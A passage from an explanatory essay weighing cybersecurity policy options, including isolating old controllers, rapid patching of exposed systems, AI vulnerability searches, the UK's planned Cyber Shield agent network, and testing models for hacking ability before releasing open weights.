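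Replacing old equipment comes second, but only because it costs much more. A utility with a limited budget could first isolate its controllers, then replace those it cannot isolate. Large software makers already have a strong case for using AI searches, as Firefox's results show. A small council may do better to buy well-maintained services from a supplier that does the searching.

Patching within hours is worth the risk of a bad update mainly for systems that outsiders can reach. On an isolated controller, a rushed patch could cause an outage while guarding against an unlikely attack. An organisation can therefore adopt the fourth measure for its exposed systems without accepting the most alarming forecasts about its other systems.

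Defensive agents are more speculative. The British government has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that will initially detect and block attacks. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC also envisages agents that might not need a person to find weaknesses and defend against them. Chismon thinks nobody has yet solved the problem of making such actions safe, so for now it makes more sense to fund the research than to rely on these agents.

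The case for restricting models depends most on the forecasts, and restrictions also disadvantage defenders. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and a small organisation may be unable to afford the alternatives. But a developer that holds back a model's weights for six months can still publish them later, whereas AISI points out that nobody can recall the copies once the weights are public. This is a reason to test highly capable models for hacking ability before their weights are released, even for people who doubt the tests will find anything alarming.
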